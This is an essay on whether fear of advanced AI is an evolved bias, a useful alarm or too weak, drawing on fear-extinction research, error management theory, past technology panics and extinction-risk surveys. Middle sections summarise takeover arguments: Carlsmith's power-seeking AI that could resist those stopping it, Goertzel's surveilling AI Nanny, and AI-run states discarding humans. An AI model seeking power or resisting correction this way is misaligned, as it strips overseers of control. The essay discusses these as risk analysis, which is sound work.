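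According to Bouton, a fear learned in one place carries over to other places fairly well, but safety learned afterwards tends to stay where the animal learned it. This difference matters for the claim that the fear will fade. Memory seems to store the safety lesson as an exception to the fear.

### When each system is stronger than the last

The settings in which people encounter AI keep changing. Someone who has relaxed around a chatbot that answers questions may next meet an agent that spends her employer's money, and later one that manages her department. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* reports that when a new setting leaves it unclear whether something is safe, the memory of the threat tends to override what was learned about its safety.

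An increase in power may make this worse. In an experiment reported in *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, participants learned that the smallest circle in a series was safe and that a medium-sized one signaled threat. They then expected the most harm from the largest circle rather than the medium-sized one. When the largest circle was the safe one, fear didn't shift towards the small circles in the same way. McClay et al. (2020), in *Generalization of conditioned fear along a dimension*, cite a similar result with faces. People who had learned to fear a slightly frightened face reacted more when the same face looked more frightened than when it looked less frightened.

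Circles are very different from AI, but the results suggest that someone who has learned to fear one AI system could fear a stronger one more, even if nothing bad has happened with the stronger one.

That reaction might also be right. A weak system may behave well only because it can't do much else. Anyone who raises a tiger cub has hundreds of harmless encounters with it, and should still become more careful as it grows. Fear that returns with each stronger system could therefore be an old fear that people never fully unlearned, or a sensible refusal to assume that a strong system will behave like a weak one. The laboratory work can't show which explanation is correct, because in a fear-extinction experiment the experimenter has made sure that the danger is gone.

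Some of Bouton's evidence gives more support to the view that the fear will fade. Rats that lose a fear in three different chambers show less of it in a new chamber than rats that lose it in only one. Fear of AI should therefore be less likely to return in a person who meets many kinds of AI over many years than in someone who has used one chatbot. The benefit is smaller if the rats also learned the fear in several places, and people pick up fear of AI from films, newspapers and friends. Exposure therapy can also help with a fear it didn't target, which is the subject of *Generalization of beneficial exposure effects to untreated stimuli from another fear category*.

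A public that has lived through many minor AI failures might be harder to frighten again than one that has seen none. In experiments with food rewards, Bouton's laboratory found that an occasional reward during extinction training made the old behaviour slower to return when regular rewards resumed. The analogy is speculative, but it fits Altman's picture of gradual change much better than it fits a sudden jump to superintelligence.

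### A case of fear falling while the belief remained

Michael Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes losing a fear of AI without ever encountering a dangerous machine. He had become gripped by what he calls the god scenario, in which a superintelligence arrives suddenly within a few decades and has complete power over humanity. The idea both terrified and tremendously excited him, and almost everything people do from day to day seemed to stop mattering. A funny video of a dog barking at its own reflection made him think of how helpless humans might one day be.

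Yet even then he would have put the probability of the scenario well below 50%. He could estimate it calmly when asked, but his mind kept returning to the scenario, and other possibilities felt much less real. His fear seems to have depended more on how vividly he imagined the outcome than on how likely he thought it was.

The god scenario gradually came to dominate his thinking less. He started research on AI safety as a global public good, which made him think concretely about other scenarios. He also came to believe he could be more useful in those scenarios, so he wanted them to be more likely. Conversations with Hanson and others helped him picture a wider range of futures. So did a special report in the Economist, although he disagreed with most of its arguments against the importance of the risk. He still thinks the god scenario is a real possibility that people should prepare for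 "assiduously".

Habituation and extinction don't explain this well, because he hadn't repeatedly faced anything like the god scenario without being hurt. The change was in how much of his attention the scenario took up. He isn't sure whether his wishes affected his estimate of the probabilities, and he doesn't trace his fear to evolution. One man's recollection can't show how common this is, but it shows that a person can become calmer about a danger without deciding that it was imaginary. So if the sleepless woman sleeps well next month, her friend shouldn't conclude that she has changed her mind.

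### Growing up with AI

Children who grow up around AI from infancy might never acquire the fear that their parents have to unlearn. Bouton's asymmetry supports this, because the first thing an animal learns about a signal is relatively stable across places and times. He therefore recommends trying to make first experiences good ones. A child whose first AI is a patient tutor would learn that AI is generally safe, and might treat any later warning as only an exception.

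Good early experience with AI is probably the best mechanism for lasting change within decades, since each new generation replaces people who learned to be afraid. But it would reduce fear just as well if the AI were dangerous. A child's good experience with an AI tutor is no evidence about a much more capable system twenty years later, yet if the early lesson generalises well, it will make that person less afraid of the later system too.

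### Closing the gap in power

If people fear agents that could overpower them, they could also become less afraid by becoming more powerful. Altman expects that some people will choose to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Ben Goertzel (2011) hopes to make many copies of himself, some of which would fuse with powerful AI minds while others stayed roughly as he is. Enhanced people could be less afraid even if the evolved disposition did not change, because they would have fewer agents to fear.

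The view that the fear will fade works only if human enhancement keeps up with AI. Goertzel reports his friend Hugo de Garis's objection that the physical limit on computation in a single grain of sand far exceeds the present computing power of the whole human race. As the machine half of a hybrid mind improved towards such limits, the human half would soon become irrelevant, and the remaining mind might be unafraid of AI mainly because it was AI itself.

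Enhancement would also create new powerful agents. Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now, and Goertzel wants people to be able to remain "legacy humans" if they prefer. Unenhanced people could find an enhanced neighbour as frightening as a machine, and perhaps more so if the neighbour had kept the human desire for status that Pinker describes.

### Changing the emotion directly

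People could also try to remove the fear with drugs or other treatments. Tranquillisers already reduce fear for a while, but Bouton describes rats that lost their fear of a signal through extinction while on a benzodiazepine and became afraid of it again once the drug had worn off.

Other researchers have tried to weaken the original memory. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* describes mice that had learned a month earlier to fear a sound paired with a shock. The mice spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open arena, and two hours later they heard the sound as a reminder before extinction training. Their fear didn't return with time, in a new setting or after a reminder of the shock. In people, *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* found that startle responses recovered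 about equally with or without a reminder before extinction. That procedure lacked the novelty step, so it doesn't refute the mouse result, but a reliable way to delete a human fear still seems some way off.

Suppose somebody finds one. It would remove the fear whether or not the danger was real, so the resulting calm would be worthless as evidence of safety. A reader who commented on Goertzel's essay raised a grim version of this, wiring people's heads into permanent ecstasy "to keep everyone out of the way" while others prepare the Singularity. (The reader preferred a more positive plan.)

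### Coming to like what repels us

Goertzel also tells readers who dislike his idea of an AI Nanny that they "may enjoy it tremendously when it comes to pass". The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to have a good Singularity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel admits that the idea is "odious" and that a large part of his own personality rebels against it.

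He argues for accepting the Nanny but gives little reason to enjoy it. He compares it to government, which people didn't need in the Stone Age but need now because the population is larger and has dangerous technologies. As technology makes it easier for a small group to cause mass destruction, he expects a powerful guardian to look better than the alternatives. In the abstract of his journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he likewise suggests that humanity may come to want the Nanny as protection against AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

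On this argument, people would accept one powerful agent because they had become more afraid of others. Their fear would have shifted to those others rather than faded. Whether they were right to accept the Nanny would depend on whether it kept its goals and gave up power on schedule. Goertzel thinks it would, because nothing in its design would make it selfish, but he concedes that it might misinterpret its goals and that the project would be risky. People who had lived happily under it for 150 years would still not know what it would do in year 200.

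### Earlier technologies

The claim that the fear will fade often relies on history, since people once worried about novels, radio and television and now mostly don't. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, gives the most careful account of this pattern. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared their habit to alcoholism, whereas many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

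Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. A new technology spreads and people start to worry about it, especially about its effect on children.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. The research comes too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology draws the worry away.

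In the cases Orben discusses, the worry subsided when something newer arrived and the old technology had become an ordinary part of life. Evidence did not calm people down in any of them. Studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive, for example, but they did little to reassure its critics.

This gives some support to the view that the fear will fade, but it applies less clearly to AI, because stronger AI will probably replace today's AI. If worry always moves to the newest technology, people may stop worrying about the chatbots of 2026 and worry about their successors instead, so fear of AI in general may persist.

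The older worries were also mostly about health and morals. Some expressed a sense of powerlessness, as when the director of the Child Study Association of America wrote of radio in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out". But parents did not think the radio had intentions of its own, so their worries about crime dramas are weak evidence about fear of an agent that could overpower people.

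An article carried by the Genetic Literacy Project goes further than Orben. In its version of the cycle, the last stage is "Moving On", and the "tech apocalypse never arrives". It mentions that Wired followed its alarmed 2000 article, "Why The Future Doesn't Need Us", with a calmer one in 2008, "Why the Future Still Needs Us A While Longer". The second title hardly retracts the first, since "A While Longer" suggests that the need is temporary. Also, a list of past panics could not include one that ended in human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it.

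### Familiarity or safety?

Railways and electricity are better tests than radio because they did kill people. In June 1889, carriages full of passengers ran backwards down a slope near Armagh in Ireland and hit another train, killing 80 people. Within months, Parliament passed a law requiring automatic brakes on passenger trains and signalling that kept trains apart. That October, a crowd in Manhattan watched the current in an overhead wire kill a lineman named John Feeks. The city soon sent workers to cut down unsafe wires, and power companies moved many lines underground. Insulation, fuses and wiring codes later made electricity in the home much safer.

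People also got used to trains and electric light over the same decades, so it's hard to say how much of the calm came from familiarity and how much from safety. Opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so no survey tracked how Victorian passengers felt from year to year. One clue is that people today who plug in a lamp without a thought still keep well away from a fallen power line. Their fear has become more selective, and it follows the danger fairly closely.

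Drivers are more like the people who live on a volcano, because most feel relaxed at the wheel even though cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Builders worked with asbestos for decades without much worry while it was giving many of them fatal diseases.

Frightened people also helped bring about the safeguards that made trains and electricity less dangerous. After Armagh, public alarm put pressure on Parliament to act. If legislators had waited for the alarm to pass, as Grady and Castro advise doing with AI, passengers might well have calmed down anyway and kept riding in trains without automatic brakes.

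## The view that the fear is evolved and still worth heeding

People can accept that natural selection made humans wary of anything that could overpower them and still think the wariness is useful. On this view, Clint may be right about where the fear comes from but wrong to call it irrational, because a fear that is mistaken most of the time can still be worth heeding.

Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who helped found evolutionary medicine, gives an example from his practice in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Randy Nesse on why evolution left us so vulnerable to depression*. A professional motorcycle racer asked for a drug to reduce his anxiety because he vomited before races and then rode dehydrated. One of the racer's friends had been killed and another was paralysed from the neck down. Nesse refused because he thought the anxiety was there to keep the man alive. The racer left angry,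 and Nesse admits that the man may have had a point.

### Why selection favours false alarms

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss generalised the idea in 2000 as error management theory. According to this theory, selection favours whichever mistake does less harm, even if people then make that mistake more often. In *Biases in Social Judgment* (2003), they argue that some biases "should not be viewed as flaws at all".

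Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, consider an animal that sees a long thin shape in the grass, where there are nine sticks for every snake. If missing a snake is 50 times as harmful as jumping away from a stick, the animal should jump even when the shape is five times as typical of sticks as of snakes. But if snakes are rare and nearly harmless, the animal should have the opposite bias and ignore some shapes that look more like snakes than sticks.

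They think other people may have been the greatest threat to life in ancestral times. Overlooking a stranger's hostility could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless stranger did little harm, so they expect people to overrate how hostile outsiders are. They don't expect the same within a group, where a false accusation could start a damaging fight between allies. In experiments they cite, darkness strengthened ethnic stereotypes about violence but had little effect on stereotypes about laziness.

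Clint could agree with all of this, since it explains why his abandoned campsite would frighten people who were in no danger. He and a defender of the fear would disagree about whether an alarm that goes off too often is a fault. (Haselton, Nettle and Nesse write about snakes, strangers and panic attacks, so applying their work to AI is an extension of it.)

### When it pays to run

Nesse calls his version the smoke detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because one that never gave false alarms might miss a fire.

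Suppose a man fetching water hears a rustle, and the probability that a lion made it is $p$. If he runs and there is no lion, he wastes some energy, $F$. If he stays and there is a lion, he ends up worse off by $M$ than if he had run. On average, running costs him $(1-p)F$ more than the best choice would have, and staying costs him $pM$ more. He should run when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

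If a needless sprint uses 200 kilocalories and failing to run from a lion does harm equivalent to losing 200,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 200 ÷ 200,200, or about 0.1%. A person should therefore run even if they are 99.8% sure that no lion is there.

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse divides the energy spent running by the full loss from an attack. This is the same rule, because a man who runs from a real lion still spends energy on the sprint, so the full loss from an attack equals $F + M$. With 300 kilocalories for running and 300,000 for an attack, the threshold is exactly 0.1%. *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, also by Nesse, reaches the same threshold with 100 and 100,000. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) makes the loss from an attack ten times smaller, which raises the threshold to 1%. All these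 numbers are illustrative, and Nesse says he could find no data on how well real alarm systems separate danger from noise.

A policy of running can be right even when most alarms are false. Suppose 1,000 people each hear a rustle that has a 1% chance of being a lion. If they all run, 990 of them run for nothing and waste a total of 198,000 kilocalories, at 200 each. If they all stay, lions catch ten of them, for a net loss of 2 million kilocalories. The loss from running is about a tenth as large.

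If an animal flees whenever the chance of a lion is at least 0.1%, fewer than 999 in 1,000 of its alarms will be false, because louder noises are more likely to be lions. Nesse often gives the 999 figure, but it applies only to noises that just reach the threshold. In one of his fuller examples, an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as running away and a tenth of noises come from real dangers, so 89% of alarms are false. If the animal could tell dangerous noises from harmless ones twice as well, that share would fall to 65%.

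### Acting on a danger without believing in it

The man by the water can run even if he thinks there is almost certainly no lion. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, complain that Haselton and Nettle treat believing something as the same as behaving as if it were true.

Their example is George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose he knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances, and that missing a chance is far worse for him than a slap in the face. He should then approach every woman he meets, though 98% of them will slap him. His behaviour looks overconfident, but his beliefs are accurate.

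McKay and Efferson also show how quickly the threshold for reacting falls as a missed danger becomes worse than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, a person should react once the danger is 50% likely. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. Even a modest difference in harm can therefore make very cautious behaviour sensible.

Selection might have distorted people's beliefs as well, but McKay and Efferson think this needs a further assumption. Someone who hears an object flying towards them does best to know exactly when it will arrive and get ready a little early. Expecting it too soon is useful only if something prevents an accurate belief, for example if the brain circuits needed to form one would use too many resources. McKay and Efferson think this may well happen, but warn that cautious behaviour alone can't show that beliefs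 are distorted, because accurate beliefs could produce the same behaviour.

This affects how much a defender of the fear of AI has to concede. If selection only made people act more cautiously, someone can support strict rules for AI companies while judging a catastrophe unlikely, without being mistaken about the risk. If selection also inflated her estimate of the risk, the critic is right that she overrates the danger, even if overrating dangers kept her ancestors alive.

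### What stronger parties have done to weaker ones

The rule still needs a value for $p$. One reason to think it isn't tiny is that groups that became much more powerful than others have often harmed them. In 1835 about 900 Māori, some of them with guns, landed on the Chatham Islands, where roughly 1,700 Moriori lived under a tradition that forbade killing. The newcomers killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved most of the rest, and by 1862 only about 100 were left.

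Cases like this are easy to find, but so are powerful countries that have lived beside weak ones for generations without invading. Conquerors also wanted land and status, and critics such as Pinker say that an AI needn't share those human desires. Animals that humans drove extinct are therefore a better comparison. Farmers who clear a forest wipe out some of the species that live there, usually without any hostility toward them.

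Competition could have a similar effect. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, imagines two countries run by AI systems, where people no longer do useful work. One country spends its resources on keeping its people happy, while the other spends less on them and more on technology. The second grows stronger, might take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people too. However, the piece also notes that bacteria survived the arrival of animals and plants, and some did well by moving into animals' guts. Humans might likewise keep a niche, since machines don't need oxygen or food. That is only mildly comforting, because many other organisms did not survive, and machines might still have a use for the land.

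Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses a well-known version of the argument about species. The fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, mainly, it seems, because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. If chimpanzees could have chosen whether to create humans, they should have been careful. People should therefore be careful about creating agents more intelligent than themselves, which Carlsmith calls "playing with fire".

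He describes the chimpanzee argument as "suggestive, but far from airtight", for several reasons. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Humans have only limited control over other species, and intelligence may not best explain that control. The reason he gives most weight is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to shape many aspects of how they build AI.

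Carlsmith remains worried because losing control of an agent differs from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. An AI that had a use for power could do both, and might outmatch the people trying to stop it. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. His argument doesn't use human fear as a premise, so it would be equally strong if humans had never evolved that fear.

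### Whether the alarm is evidence

The reader of Hanson's post who compared AIs to predators and parasites also argued that if AIs act that way, people will be right to treat them as enemies. Hanson could accept this, since he and the reader disagree mainly about how AIs will act.

Error management theory implies that selection limited the overall harm from errors by letting fear produce very frequent false alarms. This is nearly the opposite of another reader's much stronger claim, that gut feelings are often more accurate than reasoning because millions of years of evolution weeded out the bad ones.

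In Nesse's example, 89% of alarms are false. The alarm goes off for nearly every real danger, but also for 91% of harmless noises. Someone who knew only that it had gone off should raise their estimate of danger from 10% to about 11%. If it stayed silent, they should lower the estimate to about 0.05%. Obeying the alarm can still be right even though it adds almost no information, because 10% was already far above the threshold for running.

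Participants in an exchange on the forum LessWrong discussed the same question about fear in general. One thought that anyone who defends a bias by saying that it helped human ancestors has given up on reasoning better. Another saw nothing wrong with the argument where present conditions resemble ancestral ones, and noted that ancestral life also contained uncertainty and beings who could punish people severely. A third accepted the argument as an explanation of why fear is so common, but thought that modern life often sets off people's "primitive paranoia" for no good reason.

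If fear of stronger strangers was beneficial, then such strangers were dangerous often enough, and running from them took little enough energy, to make fleeing worthwhile. That is a reason to heed the fear now only if both things are still true. Advanced AI resembles the strangers in being uncertain and possibly lethal, but nobody can escape it by using 200 kilocalories to run away.

### When a false alarm is expensive

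The threshold rule applies to governments as well as to people who hear lions. Johnson and colleagues (2013) regard error management as a valuable way to improve decisions in many fields, and cite a complaint from 2000 that its techniques were "virtually unknown and unused" in many of them. But a government that uses the rule has to weigh the harm its own errors would do. Critics of AI fear can reply that a false alarm about a useful technology does far more harm than an unnecessary sprint, because cures would arrive late and people would die waiting for them.

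Nesse's own examples support this reply. In the interview he describes a radar operator who must decide whether blips are Soviet missiles or geese. The operator should demand extremely strong evidence before reporting missiles, because a false alarm could end the world. Small losses can add up as well. Many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance of a fire engine using a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. Nesse suggests that towns might be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

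A rough calculation shows how far the threshold could move for AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one death in ten and that a false alarm delays it by ten years, so 60 million people die who would otherwise have been saved. Suppose also that the danger, if real, would kill all 8.2 billion people, and that the delay would reliably prevent this. Counting only people alive now, the threshold is 60 million ÷ 8.26 billion, or about 0.7%. That is seven times the threshold for the man by the water, but far below Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10%, which also covers catastrophes that leave people alive but powerless.

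Those numbers apply only if the delay works. Unlike outrunning a lion, pausing AI development might only postpone the disaster. If a pause had a one in ten chance of preventing the disaster, $M$ would fall to 820 million lives and the threshold would rise to about 7%. If AI would also prevent half of all deaths instead of a tenth, the threshold would be about 27%. Someone who expects that much from AI and that little from a pause could accept Carlsmith's estimate and still oppose the pause. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the threshold much lower.

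Each response also has a different threshold. Testing a new model for a few weeks is a far smaller burden than stopping all development for ten years, so testing can be worthwhile at probabilities too low to justify a long pause. The automatic brakes that Parliament required after Armagh were also a fairly small burden, and people could still travel by train.

The rule can also justify too much. As $M$ grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so the rule seems to justify acting on any story that is terrible enough, however unlikely it is. Nesse calls his principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it worth believing in God. In the LessWrong exchange, one participant objected that a person who dwells on a single tiny risk has picked it from countless others without comparing them. This is a good objection to acting on a probability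 of one in a billion, but a much weaker one to acting on Carlsmith's 10%.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that the smoke detector principle implied that everyone should be extremely anxious. Nesse replied that anxiety also does harm, because it stops people from doing useful and interesting things. He once treated a cashier whom robbers had threatened with a gun at two shops within a few weeks, and afterwards just being in a grocery store felt dangerous to her. The woman who lies awake over AI suffers some of the same harm, and lying awake doesn't protect her the way running from the lion protects the man. She could take the risk seriously by writing to her senator, and she would still be better off sleeping at night.

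Wiblin also said that his smoke alarm went off every couple of days when he cooked, and that he put up with it. Nesse told him to buy a new one, because newer alarms are better at telling a fire from cooking. The equivalent for AI would be tests that reliably distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. Governments could then act on real dangers without holding back so much useful technology.

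## The view that evolution left people too calm

Nesse's smoke detector goes off at burnt toast but doesn't detect carbon monoxide, and some writers think human fear has a similar gap. Selection may have made people quick to fear the dangers their ancestors met, but a danger that looks like none of those might not frighten them, however large it is. If advanced AI is a danger of that kind, people fear it too little.

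### Gilbert's four triggers

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made this argument about climate change in a Los Angeles Times essay, which he reposted on his Random House blog under the title *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). An editor had asked him why people weren't more upset about global warming if it was as dangerous as Al Gore said. Gilbert answered that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks:

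1. Intention. People think constantly about what others want and plan, so a deliberate act grips them more than an accident does. They worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about flu, which Gilbert says kills at least 250,000 people.
2. Moral offence. People act when something insults or disgusts them. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has one about atmospheric chemistry.
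3. Immediacy. Animals have been dodging things that fly at them for hundreds of millions of years. The ability to foresee distant dangers is only a few million years old, and Gilbert thinks it still works poorly.
4. Speed. People notice abrupt changes and miss slow ones. If a refrigerator's hum rose in pitch over several weeks, nobody would hear the difference.

Superintelligence fits this list somewhat better than the climate does. It would act on goals, so the idea of it should trigger some of the alarm people feel about a hostile person. But it doesn't exist yet, so nobody can meet it, and many who worry about it expect it to be indifferent rather than hateful. Training a neural network also breaks no ancient taboo. AI does offend people when someone uses it to fake nude pictures or copy an illustrator's style, so moral anger about AI may be mostly about those uses.

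The danger isn't immediate in Gilbert's sense either, since even Hubinger's "within a decade" could be years away. AI changes quickly by historical standards, but it reaches people as a series of versions, each somewhat better than the last. Altman finds this reassuring. Gilbert's example of traffic in Los Angeles is less reassuring, because drivers put up with decades of worsening congestion that would have shut down the city if it had arrived in one day. People might similarly hand over control to AI in small steps when they would have refused to do it all at once. A sudden takeover would certainly alarm people, though perhaps too late to help.

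Gilbert was writing for a newspaper, and his comparisons are loose. Letters containing anthrax had killed five Americans in 2001, so people may have feared anthrax because they remembered the news. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and shops because of a virus, which has no intentions and breaks no moral rule. The virus was immediate and spread fast, so perhaps two triggers are enough. Gilbert doesn't say how many are needed, so it is hard to predict from his list how much people will fear something like AI, which has some of the triggers some of the time.

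### Biases that make disasters seem remote

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, reaches a similar conclusion from laboratory psychology in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He mentions ancestral life only in passing, so his chapter supports the claim that people are too calm better than it supports the claim that evolution caused this.

One of the biases he describes is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who live on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and they seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams can make this worse by stopping the small floods. People then feel safe and build on the plain, and the rare large flood does so much damage that average yearly damage rises.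 Nobody remembers a human extinction, so availability should make extinction seem less likely than it is. Similarly, people who have seen only minor AI failures might judge from those how bad a failure can be.

The affect heuristic can also lower concern, because people who like a technology tend to judge it safe. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power changed how risky people thought they were, though it had no logical bearing on the risk. He admits he made the same mistake when he first thought about future technologies, expecting the largest benefits from AI and feeling "not the least anxiety" about it. After more work he still expected those benefits, but AI had become one of his main worries, because a technology powerful enough to do that much good could also do great harm.

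People also look to each other to decide whether something is an emergency. In a 1960s experiment, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it, even as the room grew hazy. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who asks why nobody else is worried about a global risk may be relying on other people's calm in the same way. The sleepless woman's friend could be affecting her as the actors affected the participants, although people would also be calm if there were no danger.

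Some biases in the chapter can raise concern. People overestimate how many deaths newsworthy causes such as homicide produce, and they find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to be true. Yudkowsky complains that reporters cite the Terminator films almost as if they were historical cases. He doesn't assess whether the biases together produce too much fear or too little, and the experiments he cites couldn't settle it.

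### Harris on fear that doesn't arrive

In a June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist Sam Harris told his audience that he would describe something both terrifying and likely, and that most of them would find it "kind of cool". He said they wouldn't have enjoyed a talk that convinced them their grandchildren would probably starve in a famine, but that "death by science fiction" is fun. He said that he couldn't feel the appropriate emotion either.

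He assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the upper limit. He concludes that people will eventually build machines much more intelligent than themselves. He adds that even a slight difference between the machines' goals and ours could destroy us. People don't hate ants, but they kill them without a qualm when they want to put up a building.

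Pinker, Zador and LeCun dispute the last step of the argument, and a listener who rejects that step has no reason to feel afraid. So Harris's complaint applies only to people who accept the whole argument and still feel no fear. Even some people who can't find a flaw in the argument may not believe it, which is often sensible when a clever argument leads to a startling conclusion.

Harris borrows an analogy from Stuart Russell in which aliens send a message that they will arrive in 50 years and humanity should get ready. People would surely feel more urgency about this than they feel about AI. But the aliens would already exist and have a plan, so they would trigger Gilbert's alarm much more readily. They would also have evolved by natural selection, which Boudry and Friederich treat as a reason to fear aliens but not today's AI. The analogy makes it plausible that people fear AI less than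 they would fear aliens, but it doesn't establish which level of fear is right.

### What people say about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people regard extinction as a special kind of disaster. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked them whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction.

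The table gives the share of participants who agreed with him in each version of the question. The researchers divided samples of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States among the five versions.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
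| Survival leads to a very good, very long future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and forget the future unless someone reminds them of it. By contrast, 24 of 28 people devoted to reducing extinction risk agreed with Parfit in the plain version.

This is weaker evidence of excessive calm than it seems. Going from no deaths to 80% of people dying adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%, so a participant who cares mainly about people alive now gave the right answer by her own values. She could also be terrified of both catastrophes. In a separate survey, 183 Americans rated how strongly they felt that humanity should prevent its extinction, and their average answer was 6 out of 7.

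*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 to 2024 in which the median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put the chance this century at 15%. In a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, the median estimate was 6%. If the experts are roughly right, ordinary people's estimates aren't too low.

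The median American said the chance of human extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, they placed preventing extinction, on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes.

The researchers tried to change this. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants to imagine a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't make people favour extinction prevention any more when they had to weigh it against healthcare or schools. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by stakes didn't change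 people's priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Harris could reasonably cite these results, because people seem to state a frightening number without letting it affect much else. But Coleman and colleagues measured priorities, not fear, and someone who is afraid can still put sick people first because they need help today. The median American in one of the surveys thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risks, several times what it spends on its armed forces, which does not sound complacent. Where the questions gave examples of causes, AI was only one of them, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics.

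### Numbers that don't add feeling

If people feel about as bad for a thousand victims as for a million, they may underreact to the largest disasters in particular. Psychologists call this scope neglect. In the best-known example in Yudkowsky's chapter, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and base the amount on that image.

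Yudkowsky assured readers that findings like these were robust, but replications involving human victims have had more mixed results. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three failed attempts to repeat the first experiment of a 1997 study he cites. All three found the opposite effect. The research blog Data Colada repeated another well-known study, in which people offered about $15 to help one child and $18 to help twenty. In the repeats, people offered significantly more for twenty.

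A larger test, *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), did find scope neglect. Its first four studies, with 2,045 participants, found no evidence that people would donate more to a larger group, even when they answered for a growing number of recipients one step at a time. A fifth study, with 537 participants, replaced donations with contingent valuation, a survey method for putting a money value on a benefit, and found that group size did matter. Scope neglect therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

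It's also unclear how much scope neglect affects fear. A donor is thinking about strangers, whereas human extinction would kill the person considering it and everyone she loves. That can frighten her even if she ignores how many other people would die.

### Can the same past explain too much fear and too little?

Gilbert and Clint picture ancestral life in much the same way. Gilbert writes that our ancestors' greatest threat was "a man with a stick", and Clint describes a frightened forager who worries about whoever left the campsite. But Clint concludes that people fear AI too much, while someone who applies Gilbert's list to AI would probably conclude that people fear it too little.

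The evolutionary story seems able to fit any result. If people panic about AI, supporters of the story can say that selection made humans quick to fear strangers, and if people stay calm, supporters can say that selection never prepared humans for software. If people admired a superintelligence, supporters could point to an evolved attraction to powerful people. If the story can explain all of these reactions, none of them is evidence for it.

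Whether people fear AI too much or too little depends on the real danger. Suppose they put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 5%. If the true chance is 0.01%, they overestimate it by a factor of 500, and if it is 50%, they underestimate it by a factor of 10. Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is serious, warns that people should show that someone has the facts wrong before accusing them of bias, which applies to his own side too.

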